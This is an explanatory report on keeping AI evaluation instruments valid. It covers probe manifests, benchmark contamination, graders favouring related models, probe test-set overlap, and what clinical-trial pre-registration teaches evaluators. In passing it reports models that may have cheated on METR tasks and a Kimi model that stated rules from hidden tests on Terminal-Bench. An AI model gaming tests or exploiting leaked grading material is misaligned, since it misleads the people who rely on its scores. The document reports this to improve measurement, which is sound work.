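| Weights, offset, and the averages and standard deviations for standardising | To run the frozen probe |
| Exact model version, layer, token positions and prompt format | To give the probe the right activations |
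| Threshold, target rate and the benign prompts that set it | To check and reset the operating point |
| Labelled prompts that played no part in training | To measure AUROC and the true-positive rate |
| Training prompts, labels, settings and code | To refit the probe in the same way |
| The old model, or its activations on a fixed set of prompts | To fit a realignment map |

The team can list these files and their hashes in the instrument's manifest. It should keep the full text of the benign prompts, because their old scores don't help set a threshold for a new model. The code should include the rule for choosing the layer. Ravulapalli and Chadha had summary results for probes on a series of OLMo-2 models, but not the code that produced them, so nobody can check how the layers were chosen.

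The GPU type, which the manifest also records, may have little effect on a probe's operating point. Shire and Kim ran one unchanged model on two types of GPU. The activations were identical at only 1 of 17 layers, but the false-positive rate changed by less than 0.3 per cent of its value at every layer.

Activations take up the most space. Shire and Kim's cached activations and scores came to 209 GiB, so they published the code and the exact model versions needed to recompute them. Recomputing works only while the old model is available. A team that can't keep a copy of the old model should at least save the model's activations on the prompts it would use for realignment.

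## How do instruments become contaminated?

Evaluators call an instrument contaminated when its test questions or answers have reached a model that should not have seen them. This can distort scores even if every file of the instrument is unchanged. The term also covers cases where a grader favours models related to it, or where researchers fit an instrument to its own test set.

| Route | Usual effect |
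|---|---|
| Test items enter the tested model's training data | The model scores too high |
| Test items or reference answers enter the grader's training data | The grader seems to agree with people better than it would on new items |
| The grader is related to the tested model | The related model scores too high, and its rivals may score too low |
| A probe's training examples overlap or share templates with its test set | The probe looks more accurate than it is, or occasionally less |
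| Researchers pick a rubric, threshold or layer by its results on the final test set | The instrument looks more accurate than it is |
| The tested system gains access to grading material | The system scores too high |

When contamination makes a poor grader or probe look good, it may later score tested models too high or too low. If a tested system gains access to grading material, the contamination is specific to that run, so Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, recommend recording it with the score instead of with the benchmark.

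### Why does an unchanged benchmark lose validity?

A public benchmark can keep the same hash for years while copies of its questions spread across websites and training datasets. Newer models are therefore more likely to have been trained on them.

Suppose an older model saw 5 questions from a 100-question test in training and a newer one saw 30. Each model correctly answers every question it saw and 60 per cent of the rest, so the older model scores 5 + 57 = 62 and the newer one scores 30 + 42 = 72. The newer model scores 10 points higher only because it saw more of the questions in training.

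An instrument's owner can correct an error in its answer key, but *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for grammar and translation, points out that nobody can undo contamination.

Private benchmarks can also become contaminated in ways that keeping the items secret does not prevent. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a secret test in clinical genomics whose questions come from published case reports. A model trained on those reports may recall the answer without having seen the question. A forecasting question becomes a test of memory once the training data include the outcome. New questions can also follow an old template that the model has learned well.

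Scores can rise because models improve, so a rise alone is not evidence of contamination. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) chose questions on which a pool of models scored between 46.9 and 74.6 per cent, and froze the pool of models on 24 August 2026. Seven weeks later, 22 of the 108 models on the public leaderboard scored above that range, and the best reached 91.6 per cent. The leaderboard included newer models, so a leak is not needed to explain the higher scores.

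Age and contamination are also hard to separate across benchmarks. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) found that 40 benchmarks with documented problems, such as contamination or wrong answers, were more saturated than 20 without. But the 40 were older, averaging 51.5 months compared with 30.9, and people may have examined them more closely.

### Four base models

The most direct evidence of exposure comes from models that write out test items that were not in their prompts. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models on 20 benchmarks. Each model got a few solved examples and a test question, and could keep writing after answering. A test item counted as leaked only if the model then reproduced its whole question, any answer options and the reference answer. One model reproduced a programming problem including the typo "examble".

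The study also recalculated each model's average score with all leaked items marked wrong:

| Base model | Leaked items in HumanEval, a programming test | Average score | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last, which is strong evidence that its original lead is unreliable. But the adjusted score does not measure its ability either, because ERNIE would have solved some of the leaked problems anyway. In the example of the two models, marking the newer model's 30 leaked answers wrong would give it a score of 42, although it could solve 60 problems unaided.

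The adjustment can also be too small, because it misses leaked items that a model does not reproduce exactly. HumanEval+ uses the same problems as HumanEval with more thorough tests. ERNIE had evidently seen nearly all of these problems, but only 6.1 per cent of HumanEval+ counted as leaked, because the model's solution also had to match the reference solution word for word.

The same study looked for knowledge of hidden tests in two versions of the Kimi model on tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0. While solving the tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules from the hidden tests that were not in its instructions on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3. A judge model counted these cases, and some could be good guesses. For example, one task asked for four-part vocal harmony, and the model named the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test used, but music textbooks give similar ranges.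 Guesswork is less likely to explain the whole difference between the versions, unless the newer one is much better at guessing.

### How much does exposure raise a score?

A model may have seen an item without benefiting from it. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measures the benefit using 2,048 new tasks, each a small database query or Python program with one missing value. The model must choose the value from four candidates. The correct one is arbitrary, so a model that has not seen the answer can only guess.

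For each kind of task, Singh then trained two sets of added weights for each of two models, one set on the answers to each half of the tasks. Singh could then compare a model's accuracy on the same task with and without exposure to the answer. Accuracy without exposure was close to 25 per cent, as expected from guessing. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the kind of task.

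Rewording the tasks made little difference, with gains of 3.2 to 10.3 points. When Singh also renamed the data fields, gains of 2.8 to 5.6 points remained. Paraphrasing a leaked benchmark therefore isn't enough to decontaminate it.

The design is good evidence that exposure caused the gains, because the tasks were the same in both conditions. But subtracting these gains from other benchmark scores would be a mistake, because Singh showed the model each answer 64 times in a short final stage of training, while a real benchmark might appear once among billions of documents or many times in a targeted training set. Models can also solve real benchmark questions without having seen the answers.

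### Public, private or regularly renewed items?

Fixed public items are the easiest to check because anyone can look for errors in them, repeat the evaluation and compare results from different years. But these comparisons become less trustworthy as the items' exposure grows.

Keeping test items private slows contamination. M-GATE has a public leaderboard but a private test set, and publishes only examples that are not in the test. Outsiders then have to trust the owner about the quality of the questions and the grading, even if salted commitments show that the items have not changed. Privacy is also incomplete when the tested model runs on its developer's servers, because every evaluation sends the questions there.

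Regularly replacing a benchmark's items leaves little time for models to be trained on them before the test. Singh cites LiveBench and LiveCodeBench as examples. But each new set has to be linked to the previous one, which adds uncertainty. Outsiders can check the old questions once the owner publishes them, but by then the scores are already out.

A reasonable compromise is to keep a fixed private set for tracking trends, publish a small sample of similar items, and periodically replace part of the private set. The owner can publish the retired items so that outsiders can check them. If models do much better on the published items than on private ones of the same kind and difficulty, contamination is a plausible explanation.

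### METR's public and private tasks

Of the 228 tasks METR used to estimate time horizons, 34 were public, with a request not to train on them. In March 2026, METR recalculated the horizons using only the private tasks. The 50% horizon usually changed by no more than 5 to 10 per cent, sometimes upwards, but for Claude Opus 4.6 it fell by 40 per cent, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

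Contamination could produce this drop, but so could the choice of tasks. Nearly all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five public AI research tasks. On four of them, the previous model, Opus 4.5, succeeded in 0 to 50 per cent of attempts, and Opus 4.6 in 86 to 100 per cent. In these tasks, a model has to optimise something, and Opus 4.6 also did unusually well on other optimisation tasks in its developer's tests. METR had no private RE-Bench tasks, so removing the public ones removed a whole category in which the model may simply be strong.

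Anthropic, which develops Claude, told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR ran simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorised RE-Bench. This doesn't rule out contamination, because outsiders can't verify Anthropic's denial and a model can benefit from material it can't recite. METR's explanation is that a few tasks can have a large effect on one model's horizon, and this fits the evidence at least as well as contamination does. The drop is also within METR's usual margin of error.

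New private optimisation tasks of similar difficulty would be a better test. If Opus 4.6 did equally well on them, contamination would be an unlikely explanation for its RE-Bench results.

### Graders that favour their relatives

Developers often train a new model on text written by a stronger one. If the stronger model later grades the new one, it may prefer answers that resemble its own. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate "student" copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers. All three large models then judged the students against each other on 1,305 questions.

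The leakage score for two judges measures how much they favour their own students. Suppose each judge gives its own student a win rate of 60 per cent, while the other judge gives that student 40 per cent. The average is 50 per cent, and each judge scores its own student 10 points above it, so the leakage score is 10/50, or 20 per cent.

For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score depended on how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data:

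| Relation between the judge and the writer of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer trained on the judge's own answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The bias did not appear for every pair of judges. The score for GPT-4o and Llama was −0.1 per cent, which could mean that neither judge favours its student or that both favour the same style, since the score can't detect a shared preference. It also doesn't use human ratings, so it can't show which judge is right.

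In a separate test against human judgements, GPT-4 erred in favour of its student models more often than against them, by 17.8 percentage points. Calibration on a held-out set reduced this gap to 7.3 points, but paraphrasing the answers or changing the judge's instructions did not help.

Hiding the models' names is unlikely to help much either. Li and colleagues' judges were no better than chance at recognising their own students' answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge of medical answers ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and revealing which model wrote each answer changed the bias by only about 8 per cent.

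Other evidence on self-preference is mixed. One of the judges in *K-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on scientific requests, favoured its own work by 0.83 points, about twice the gap between first and second place. It also ranked a model from the same company second of nine, while the other two judges ranked that model fourth. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable tendency for models to prefer their own text to other models' text. It also cites a study of 20 judges in which, when answers were equal in quality, eight judges favoured their own and nine favoured those of other models. In *CoEval* (2026), correcting for judges' preference for models from their own family changed scores by at most 0.016 and did not change any rankings.

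Self-preference depends on the judge and the task, so an evaluator can't assume its size. Using several judges and excluding any related to the tested model is an easy precaution.

The problem is worst when the tested system contains the grader. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) used Umbrela, an LLM grader, to reorder the results of 60 document-retrieval systems. Human assessors generally preferred the new order, so developers have good reason to build the grader into their systems. But Umbrela could no longer evaluate the reordered systems reliably. Twelve of them scored above 0.95 out of 1 with Umbrela, but 0.68 to 0.72 with the human assessors' labels. Umbrela's scores and the human labels differed on which system was better in 18 per cent of pairs, up from 8 per cent before the reordering.

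Dietz and colleagues also warn that a grader trained on public test collections may match the human labels because it has memorised them, and then do worse on new topics. They recommend collecting new labels regularly and having a trusted organisation keep some topics hidden.

### When a probe has seen its test set

Researchers usually test a probe on examples they did not use to train it, but the two sets can still be too similar. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes to detect malicious prompts, using 18 datasets with 105,000 examples. Six datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only benign ones, so a probe could often get the label right just by recognising the dataset. A classifier trained to identify which dataset a prompt came from was right 96.6 per cent of the time.

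With Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's AUROC was 0.996 when training and test examples came from the same datasets. When Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time, the AUROC fell to 0.912. Across four models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. The AUROC on the datasets' official test sets was 0.997, so using the official splits did not remove the gap.

Shared templates can have the same effect. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) trained a classifier to recognise text that tries to hijack an AI system. The classifier was 100.0 per cent accurate on a random tenth of the data and 75.5 per cent accurate when most of the test attacks belonged to types missing from training. New attack types may also be harder to detect, so templates may not explain the whole drop. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026), probes reached a median AUROC of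 0.99 in the usual test but 0.87 when they had to distinguish each attacked conversation from an otherwise identical clean one.

Overlap can also make a probe look worse. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, used pairs of nearly identical examples with opposite labels. A random split often put one member of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set, so the probe gave the test example the label of its training counterpart. At one layer, accuracy was 24 per cent, far below chance. Keeping both members of each pair on the same side of the split raised accuracy to 56 per cent.

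Yen's study also shows the danger of choosing a layer on the test set. The same kind of probe had an AUROC of 0.98 at layer 28 and 0.53 at layer 22. Even random directions had AUROCs ranging from about 0.09 to 0.91 at layer 28. A researcher who tries enough layers or directions will probably find one that looks good by luck.

If a researcher tries 20 probes on 100 examples and each probe is truly 60 per cent accurate, each result has a standard error of about 4.9 percentage points. The best of 20 independent results is on average about 1.9 standard errors too high, so the best probe appears to be about 69 per cent accurate. Probes tested on the same examples tend to make similar errors, which makes this overestimate smaller.

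Setting a detector's threshold on evaluation data can also contaminate the instrument. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) set each detector's threshold on the same benign examples used to evaluate it, and acknowledges that this favours the detectors. The study of clean and attacked conversations avoided this problem for layers by choosing them on a fifth of the training data.

### What can each control detect?

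No single check covers all the routes:

| Control | What it can detect or prevent | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Marker string | Training files that contain the string | Copies without the string |
| Overlap search | Exact or nearly exact copies | Paraphrases, translations and secret training data |
| Completion test with negative controls | Items the model can reproduce | Items that help the model but that it can't reproduce |
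| Grouped split | Accuracy that depends on related examples | Relations the team did not group by |
| Test set used once | Tuning on the test set | Leaks that happened earlier |

A marker string is a unique piece of random text that the owner puts in every benchmark file. Developers can use it to exclude these files from training. If a model can complete the string, it was almost certainly trained on a file that contains it. But that file may not have included the test items, and anyone who copies a question to a website can leave the string out.

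Overlap searches require access to the training data. *What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026) searched 55 billion tokens of web text for 13-token sequences from test items and found matches for 2 to 3 per cent of the items, mostly in source pages such as WikiHow. It also checked whether models trained on text from after a benchmark's release assigned higher probability to the right answers, and they did not. Together, these checks make a large effect from contamination unlikely, but the search covered only a sample of the text and can't rule out leakage.

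Finding an overlap between training and test data doesn't explain a score. Liu searched the training data of PIGuard, a detector of hijacking attempts, and found 1,116 full inputs from BIPIA, a public benchmark. With false alarms held to 1 per cent, PIGuard caught 95.1 per cent of the attacks in BIPIA and only 2.1 per cent in AgentDojo, a different benchmark. PIGuard had also been trained on most of a third collection of attacks, as short prompts. When Liu hid the attacks from that collection inside longer text, PIGuard caught 52.1 per cent of those it had been trained on and 55.8 per cent of the rest. Training on inputs in the same form as the test seems to have mattered more than training on the attacks themselves.

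A completion test needs negative controls, items that the model can't have seen, to show how often the test produces a match without a leak. WinoGrande was an accidental control in the test of the four base models. Between 12.6 and 14.4 per cent of its items appeared to have leaked into each model. Its items are pairs of sentences that differ by a few words, so a model can often construct the second sentence from the first. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* therefore did not treat those matches as evidence of a leak. The best controls are new items in the same style, written after the model's training ended.

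In a grouped split, each group of related examples goes entirely into either the training set or the test set. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for attack detectors, assigns every paraphrase to the same set as its original and publishes hashes of the split. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) kept all questions about the same person together. Grouping made little difference in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a study of probes that detect errors in reasoning, where AUROC differed by at most 0.003 between grouped and ordinary splits. This is evidence that the probes did not depend on shared templates.

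The last control is to choose the rubric, threshold and layer on development data and open the final test set only once. Hashes don't record how many times researchers have looked at their results on the test set, so researchers can log every use or have someone else hold the set and run the final evaluation. If the result leads them to change the instrument, they need a new test set to measure the revised version.

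## What do clinical trials lock, and which of their rules carry over?

Medical researchers can also be tempted to adjust a measurement after seeing the results, and regulators have had rules against this for decades. In a typical drug trial, researchers randomly assign patients to the drug or a placebo, an inactive copy. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the staff who treat and assess them know who received which.

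Many of the rules come from ICH, an international council of drug regulators and companies. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued the council's statistical guideline as *E9 Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998). ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019) extends that guideline, and the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026) covers the conduct of trials. Separately, SPIRIT 2025 lists what a trial's plan should contain, and *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists what its final report should contain.

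### From protocol to unblinding

| Step | What the researchers do | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Name the primary endpoint and the main analysis before the trial begins | Picking the outcome with the best result |
| Registration | Enter the endpoints in a public registry | Rewriting the protocol unnoticed |
| Statistical analysis plan | Specify the calculations in detail | Picking the most favourable analysis |
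| Blinded assessment | Judge each patient's outcome without knowing the treatment | Scores that follow the assessor's expectations |
| Blind review | Settle exclusions, outliers and missing values | Dropping inconvenient patients |
| Database lock | Close the checked data to further edits | Late corrections that favour one group |
| Unblinding | Reveal the treatments and record when | Disputes about who knew what |
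| Analysis | Follow the plan and label anything extra as exploratory | Presenting a lucky finding as a prediction |

The primary endpoint is the outcome researchers will use to judge the treatment, and its definition has to be exact. Naming "mortality" isn't enough under FDA's E9, because researchers could compare either the share of patients alive on a certain date or how long patients survived.

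Researchers have similar freedom in choosing a threshold. Suppose a trial of a blood-pressure drug defines success as a diastolic pressure below 90, and 48 per cent of patients succeed with the drug and 47 per cent with the placebo. With a threshold of 85, the figures are 30 and 22 per cent. A researcher who sees both results could easily find a medical reason to prefer 85. E9 therefore says that redefining the primary endpoint after unblinding is almost always unacceptable.

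The 2019 addendum deals with a different ambiguity, which arises when patients stop taking the drug or start another one. Researchers have to decide in advance whether they want to know the effect of being prescribed the drug or the effect of taking it. The exact quantity they choose to estimate is called the estimand.

Trials have a blind review because no analysis plan foresees every problem in the data. After the last observation, but before anyone learns who received which treatment, the statisticians look for missing values, outliers and patients who should not have been in the trial. They may still update the plan, and they record any change to its main features as an amendment to the protocol. Anyone who has seen results by treatment stays out of the review.

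The blind sometimes breaks early, for instance when a doctor needs to know what a very ill patient has taken. ACRO's *Safeguard Blinding in Data Governance* (2025), a guide from an association of companies that run trials, advises researchers to document every such case, including accidents, and to assess its effect on the results.

### Does registration enforce itself?

Registration is useful only if someone compares the finished report with the plan. *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials* (Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2004) compares reports with protocols for 102 published trials that two Danish ethics committees had approved in 1994 and 1995. The committees held the protocols on paper, so ordinary readers could not check them.

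Of the 82 trials that named a primary outcome, 51 had a major discrepancy between the protocol and the published articles. In 26 trials, the articles demoted a primary outcome, and in 20 they left one out. In 12, they promoted an outcome that the protocol had listed as less important, and in 11 they introduced a primary outcome that the protocol did not mention. Some trials had more than one of these discrepancies, and none of the articles acknowledged a change.

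The changes to primary outcomes did not consistently favour positive findings. They favoured statistically significant results in 16 trials and non-significant ones in 14, and were mixed or unclear in the other 21. The evidence of bias is stronger for outcomes in general. Articles were more likely to report an outcome fully if its result was significant. The odds were 2.4 times as high for outcomes measuring a treatment's benefits and 4.7 times as high for those measuring its harms. Of the 49 researchers who replied to a survey, 42 denied having any unreported outcomes, although the documents of all 42 trials showed some.

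Public registries were meant to solve this problem. By 2015, several countries legally required registration. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked how well it was working in *COMPare*. They examined all 67 trials published in five leading medical journals over six weeks and compared the outcomes in each report with those set before the trial began. They accepted any change disclosed in the report.

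| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes reported correctly | Outcomes added without saying so | Correction letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 4 of 9 | 32 | 5 of 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 1 of 4 | 25 | 2 of 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 18 of 22 | 53 | 0 of 11 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 24 of 34 | 192 | 16 of 20 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 27 of 28 | 63 | 0 of 20 |
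| Total | 67 | 74 of 97 | 365 | 23 of 58 |

The reports omitted 19 of the 97 primary outcomes and 367 of the 818 secondary outcomes. The count of added outcomes depends partly on a strict rule that treats each measurement time as a separate outcome. One *BMJ* trial, which measured depression and anxiety at several times, had 21 added outcomes under this rule, and its researchers objected that the method exaggerates the problem. There is still a good reason for the rule, because a researcher who measures an outcome at six times can choose to report the most favorable result.

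Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 trials with discrepancies. *The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to publish the letters it accepted. The *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that readers could compare the documents themselves, but the check had taken trained researchers between one and seven hours per trial. The journal also said it lacked space for all the planned outcomes, although its reports had added an average of 2.9 unplanned ones. Editors at *Annals* argued that planned outcomes can turn out to be wrong and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". CONSORT already allows for this, since researchers can change an outcome if they report the change and the reason.

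In a companion paper, also titled *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analysed the replies of 20 research teams. Several thought it was enough to fix the outcomes before unblinding. The team behind PATHWAY-2, a trial of blood-pressure drugs, pointed out that it had published its analysis plan before anyone saw the data split by treatment. That is a reasonable defence against the charge of picking a favourable outcome, but it doesn't excuse leaving the changes out of the report. The trial's registry entries and protocol also contained conflicting lists of outcomes, so readers could not tell which list was the plan.

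### A new endpoint in the middle of ACTT-1

A change of endpoint can be legitimate. Evans (2007), in *When and How Can Endpoints Be Changed*, gives results from other trials and better biological markers as possible reasons. A well-documented example is ACTT-1, which tested the antiviral drug remdesivir on 1,063 adults in hospital with Covid-19. America's National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) ran the trial during the first months of the pandemic:

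| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 February | The registry lists the primary outcome as patients' condition on day 15, on a seven-point scale |
| 21 February | Enrolment begins |
| 20 March | The registry changes to an eight-point scale |
| 22 March | Trial statisticians propose using time to recovery instead |
| 2 April | The trial team finalises the change |
| 16 April | The new outcome appears in the public registry |
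| 19 April | Enrolment ends |
| 27 April | The independent monitoring board reviews the results by treatment |
| 29 April | NIAID announces that the drug works |

The change was made because data from outside the trial had indicated that Covid-19 could last longer than doctors had thought, so a single check on day 15 could miss a drug's benefit. For example, if a drug cut the typical recovery time from 22 days to 18, most patients in both groups would still be ill on day 15.

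The statisticians who proposed the change did not know which patients were receiving remdesivir and had seen no outcome data. At that point, 72 patients had enrolled according to the trial team, or 77 according to KQED, a Californian broadcaster. Both numbers are small compared with the final enrolment.

Critics objected mainly to how NIAID and the manufacturer, Gilead, presented the result. BMJ's *Remdesivir in the plague year* (2020) points out that neither announcement on 29 April mentioned the new endpoint. CEBM, an Oxford centre for evidence-based medicine, adds in *The FDA has authorised remdesivir for use in COVID-19 patients* that the registry listed 27 further outcomes that nobody had yet reported. CEBM accepts that researchers may switch outcomes if they declare and explain the switch when they report the results. The trial's first full report, published on 22 May, did both.

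The later results are good evidence that the switch did not create the finding. Patients on remdesivir recovered in a median of 11 days, compared with 15 on the placebo. On the original endpoint, their odds of being in a better condition on day 15 were 1.5 times as high (95 per cent confidence interval 1.18 to 1.91). Fewer patients on remdesivir died, but that difference could have been due to chance under either plan.

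Outsiders still have to rely on the trial team's own account of who knew what in March. The public record shows only that the new endpoint was in place by 16 April. Enrolment was almost over by then, but the board's review was still 11 days away. Registering the change on 2 April would have provided better evidence and taken no extra work.

Like ACTT-1, the Covid-19 trial ACTIV-5 changed an endpoint. According to *The statistical design and analysis of pandemic platform trials*, it did so for one drug after outside evidence about that drug appeared. The new endpoint was death or the need for a ventilator, which regulators would find more persuasive than a score on day 8. The paper gives the same condition for such changes, that the staff who make them must not know how the treatment groups compare.

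### How can researchers plan for change?

In an adaptive design, the protocol lists the changes researchers may make as results come in, such as stopping early, dropping a dose or enrolling more patients. A committee outside the trial usually reviews the interim results and tells the investigators only whether to continue, stop or make a planned change.

Each look at the data adds another chance of a false success, just as repeated checks for grader drift add false alarms, so adaptive designs require stronger evidence at each look.

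Yarahmadi, Dodd and colleagues (2025), in *Group‐Sequential Designs With an Externally‐Driven Change of Primary Endpoint*, illustrate this with simulated data modelled on ACTT-1. The simulated trial allows up to five looks at the data. A single test would require the benefit to be at least 1.96 standard errors above zero, but the first three looks require 2.58, 2.50 and 2.41. The observed benefit is 1.78 standard errors at the first look, 2.15 at the second and 3.02 at the third, so the trial stops at the third. Under the single-test limit of 1.96, it would have stopped at the second.

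They then suppose that the researchers change the endpoint after the trial has stopped, for reasons unrelated to its data. The ordinary test is still too lenient, because the trial stopped when the first endpoint looked good, and a related endpoint will tend to look good at the same time. With a correlation of 0.715 between the two test results, the correct limit for the new endpoint is 2.09 standard errors instead of 1.96. The result is 2.24, so it passes. ACTT-1 avoided this problem because the team changed the endpoint before any interim look at the data. An AI team has the same problem if it watches a leaderboard for months and then switches to a related benchmark.

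The FDA applies a similar idea to medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer normally needs a new review before it makes a significant change to an authorised device. Since December 2022, US law has allowed manufacturers to include a predetermined change control plan in their application. The plan describes future changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application.

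For example, a company might sell software that finds strokes on brain scans. Its plan could allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided the software still finds 90 per cent of the strokes in a locked test set and raises no more false alarms than before. The company could release a version that passes to hospitals, but it would need a new application for a version that also looks for tumours, however well that version performs.

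AI evaluators could write the same kind of rule for their instruments. If a provider withdraws the model used as a grader, for example, the plan might allow the team to replace it with any successor that passes a stated audit on the anchor set. The team would then have chosen the standard before seeing which tested models score higher under the new grader.

### Which rules carry over well?

Hiding which model wrote an answer takes only a few lines of code. A program gives every answer a random label, mixes the answers from all the models, and keeps the key in a file that graders and analysts can't open. The graders mark the answers, the team settles any problems, and someone records a hash of the finished scores before the program opens the key. Blinding a drug trial is harder because it needs specially made placebos. ACTT-1 ran short of its matching placebo, and some hospitals had to hide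 the infusions inside opaque bags and tubing covers.

Independent adjudication also carries over. Surgeons can't be blind to the operation they perform, so FDA's E9 recommends that other medical staff, who don't know which treatment each patient received, assess the patients. Similarly, a developer can ask people outside the team that built a model to settle disputed grades from coded transcripts. This would suit METR's reviews of attempts in which a model may have cheated.

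The trial rules on exclusions are stricter than common practice in AI evaluation. Under E9, researchers can leave out patients who fail an entry criterion without risking bias only if four conditions hold:

1. They measured the criterion before assigning treatments.
2. They can detect violations completely objectively.
3. They checked every patient equally carefully.
4. They exclude every violation they find.

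The physicists who corrected PHYBench and three other benchmarks reviewed only questions that one model had failed, so they did not meet the third condition.

Trials also have a useful default for missing results. The main analysis normally keeps patients in the group they were randomly assigned to, even if they stopped taking the drug, because patients who stop may differ from those who continue. The corresponding rule for an AI evaluation is to count every question sent, including those that led to refusals, timeouts or unreadable replies. A second analysis can leave these out, as trials often do with patients who did not follow the protocol. If the two results differ widely, readers know that the missing answers matter.

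The team should decide about exclusions one answer at a time, with all the models' answers mixed together, before anyone computes a total. This precaution is more important in AI evaluation than in medicine. Two groups in a drug trial often have similar results, so a statistician who sees the data labeled "group 1" and "group 2" may not be able to guess which group received the drug. But a new AI model may score 20 points higher than an old one, so anyone who sees the totals could easily guess which code belongs to which model.

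AI evaluators can skip random assignment, a major part of many clinical trials. Researchers assign patients to treatments at random because the same person usually can't take both the drug and the placebo under identical conditions. Evaluators can give every model the same questions, so they don't need to worry that one model got easier ones.

### Where do AI evaluations differ?

A model's style can still identify it after its name is removed. Trials have a similar problem when a drug has an obvious side effect, and E9 suggests hiding the revealing test results from the investigators. Evaluators can strip formatting or show the grader only the final answer, but this doesn't work when they want to judge the writing itself. Hiding names also does little about a grader's preferences, as the preference leakage experiments showed. Blinding is therefore most useful with human graders who expect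 a certain model to win, and evaluators also need to check model graders for bias towards related models.

A more basic difference is that a trial ends, while a benchmark may remain in use for years. A trial's researchers lock one database, unblind it once and publish. After a benchmark's first release, everyone knows how the existing models score, so a team that revises the rubric in the third year can be blind only to the results of future models. A hosted grader can also change after the scores are locked, so in a long series the team has to freeze the instrument as well as the data.

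Rerunning an evaluation also takes far less time and effort than repeating a trial, which might take years and involve hundreds of patients. A laboratory can repeat many evaluations overnight and publish the best result. If a model's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of five runs will be about 1.7 points too high on average. The laboratory's report should therefore list every run, including pilots and failures. Easy reruns also let outsiders with access to the model and the instrument check an evaluation by repeating it.

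Finally, drug companies need other people's approval. An ethics committee reviews the protocol, a monitoring board may watch the results, and a regulator can refuse to let the company sell the drug. An AI developer often writes the plan, runs the evaluation and publishes the results itself, so breaking the plan may have no consequences. Even with all these bodies overseeing medicine, most of the trials in the COMPare study had undeclared discrepancies.

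AI evaluators could at least make the comparison easier. The COMPare team needed hours per trial because researchers describe outcomes in prose, often worded differently in the registry and the article. If an evaluation plan gives every measure a fixed identifier, a program can list the missing and added measures in seconds. Someone independent of the developer would still have to publish that list, since journals never published 35 of the 58 letters about medical trials.

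## How can a frozen plan be amended without losing its value?

Plans for AI evaluations often need changes soon after they are frozen. A parser may fail on an unexpected answer format, a provider may withdraw a model, two people may read the same line of a rubric differently, or the grading code may contain a bug. *Patching the Protocol* (Chen, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) points out that part of such a plan is a program, and programs have bugs. Each of the paper's three experiments needed a repair.

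In one of them, a language model designed rules for paying 20 workers from a budget of 50. A rule passed only if no worker could lose money, which in practice meant paying everyone at least 3, or 60 in total, so no rule could have passed. A trial run exposed the problem before the experiment began, and Chen and colleagues raised the budget to 100. If they had kept to the original plan, they could easily have concluded that language models can't design payment rules.

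### What had the researchers seen?

A change to a plan is most trustworthy when the researchers could not have known how it would affect the results. An amendment is a change that the team records before seeing any result it affects. The higher budget was an amendment because no data existed yet.

A correction is a change made after results exist that makes the instrument or the analysis do what the plan already required. Chen and colleagues made one in an experiment on factory scheduling. Their plan was to replace any case that had no workable schedule, but their code did this only for training cases. The program had saved 37 pairs of test cases when it crashed on a held-out case with no workable schedule. The repair required no new decision because the plan already covered every case.

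A deviation is any other departure from the plan, whether the team chose it after seeing results or only noticed it later. Xu and Chen, for example, deviated unintentionally when they failed to commit a set of hashes in time.

A late change counts as a correction only if researchers can point to the sentence in the plan that the old code violated. Otherwise, it is a deviation, even if it is sensible.

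### What should an amendment record?

An amendment should contain enough detail for a reader to reconstruct the old plan and judge the reason for the change. This invented entry changes how a parser reads answers:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Old text | Count a reply as wrong if no line begins with "Answer:" |
| New text | If no line begins with "Answer:", use the option letter in the last sentence; if there is none, count the reply as wrong |
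| Reason | 9 of 200 pilot replies gave a clear answer in a sentence |
| Date | 3 March, one day before the main run |
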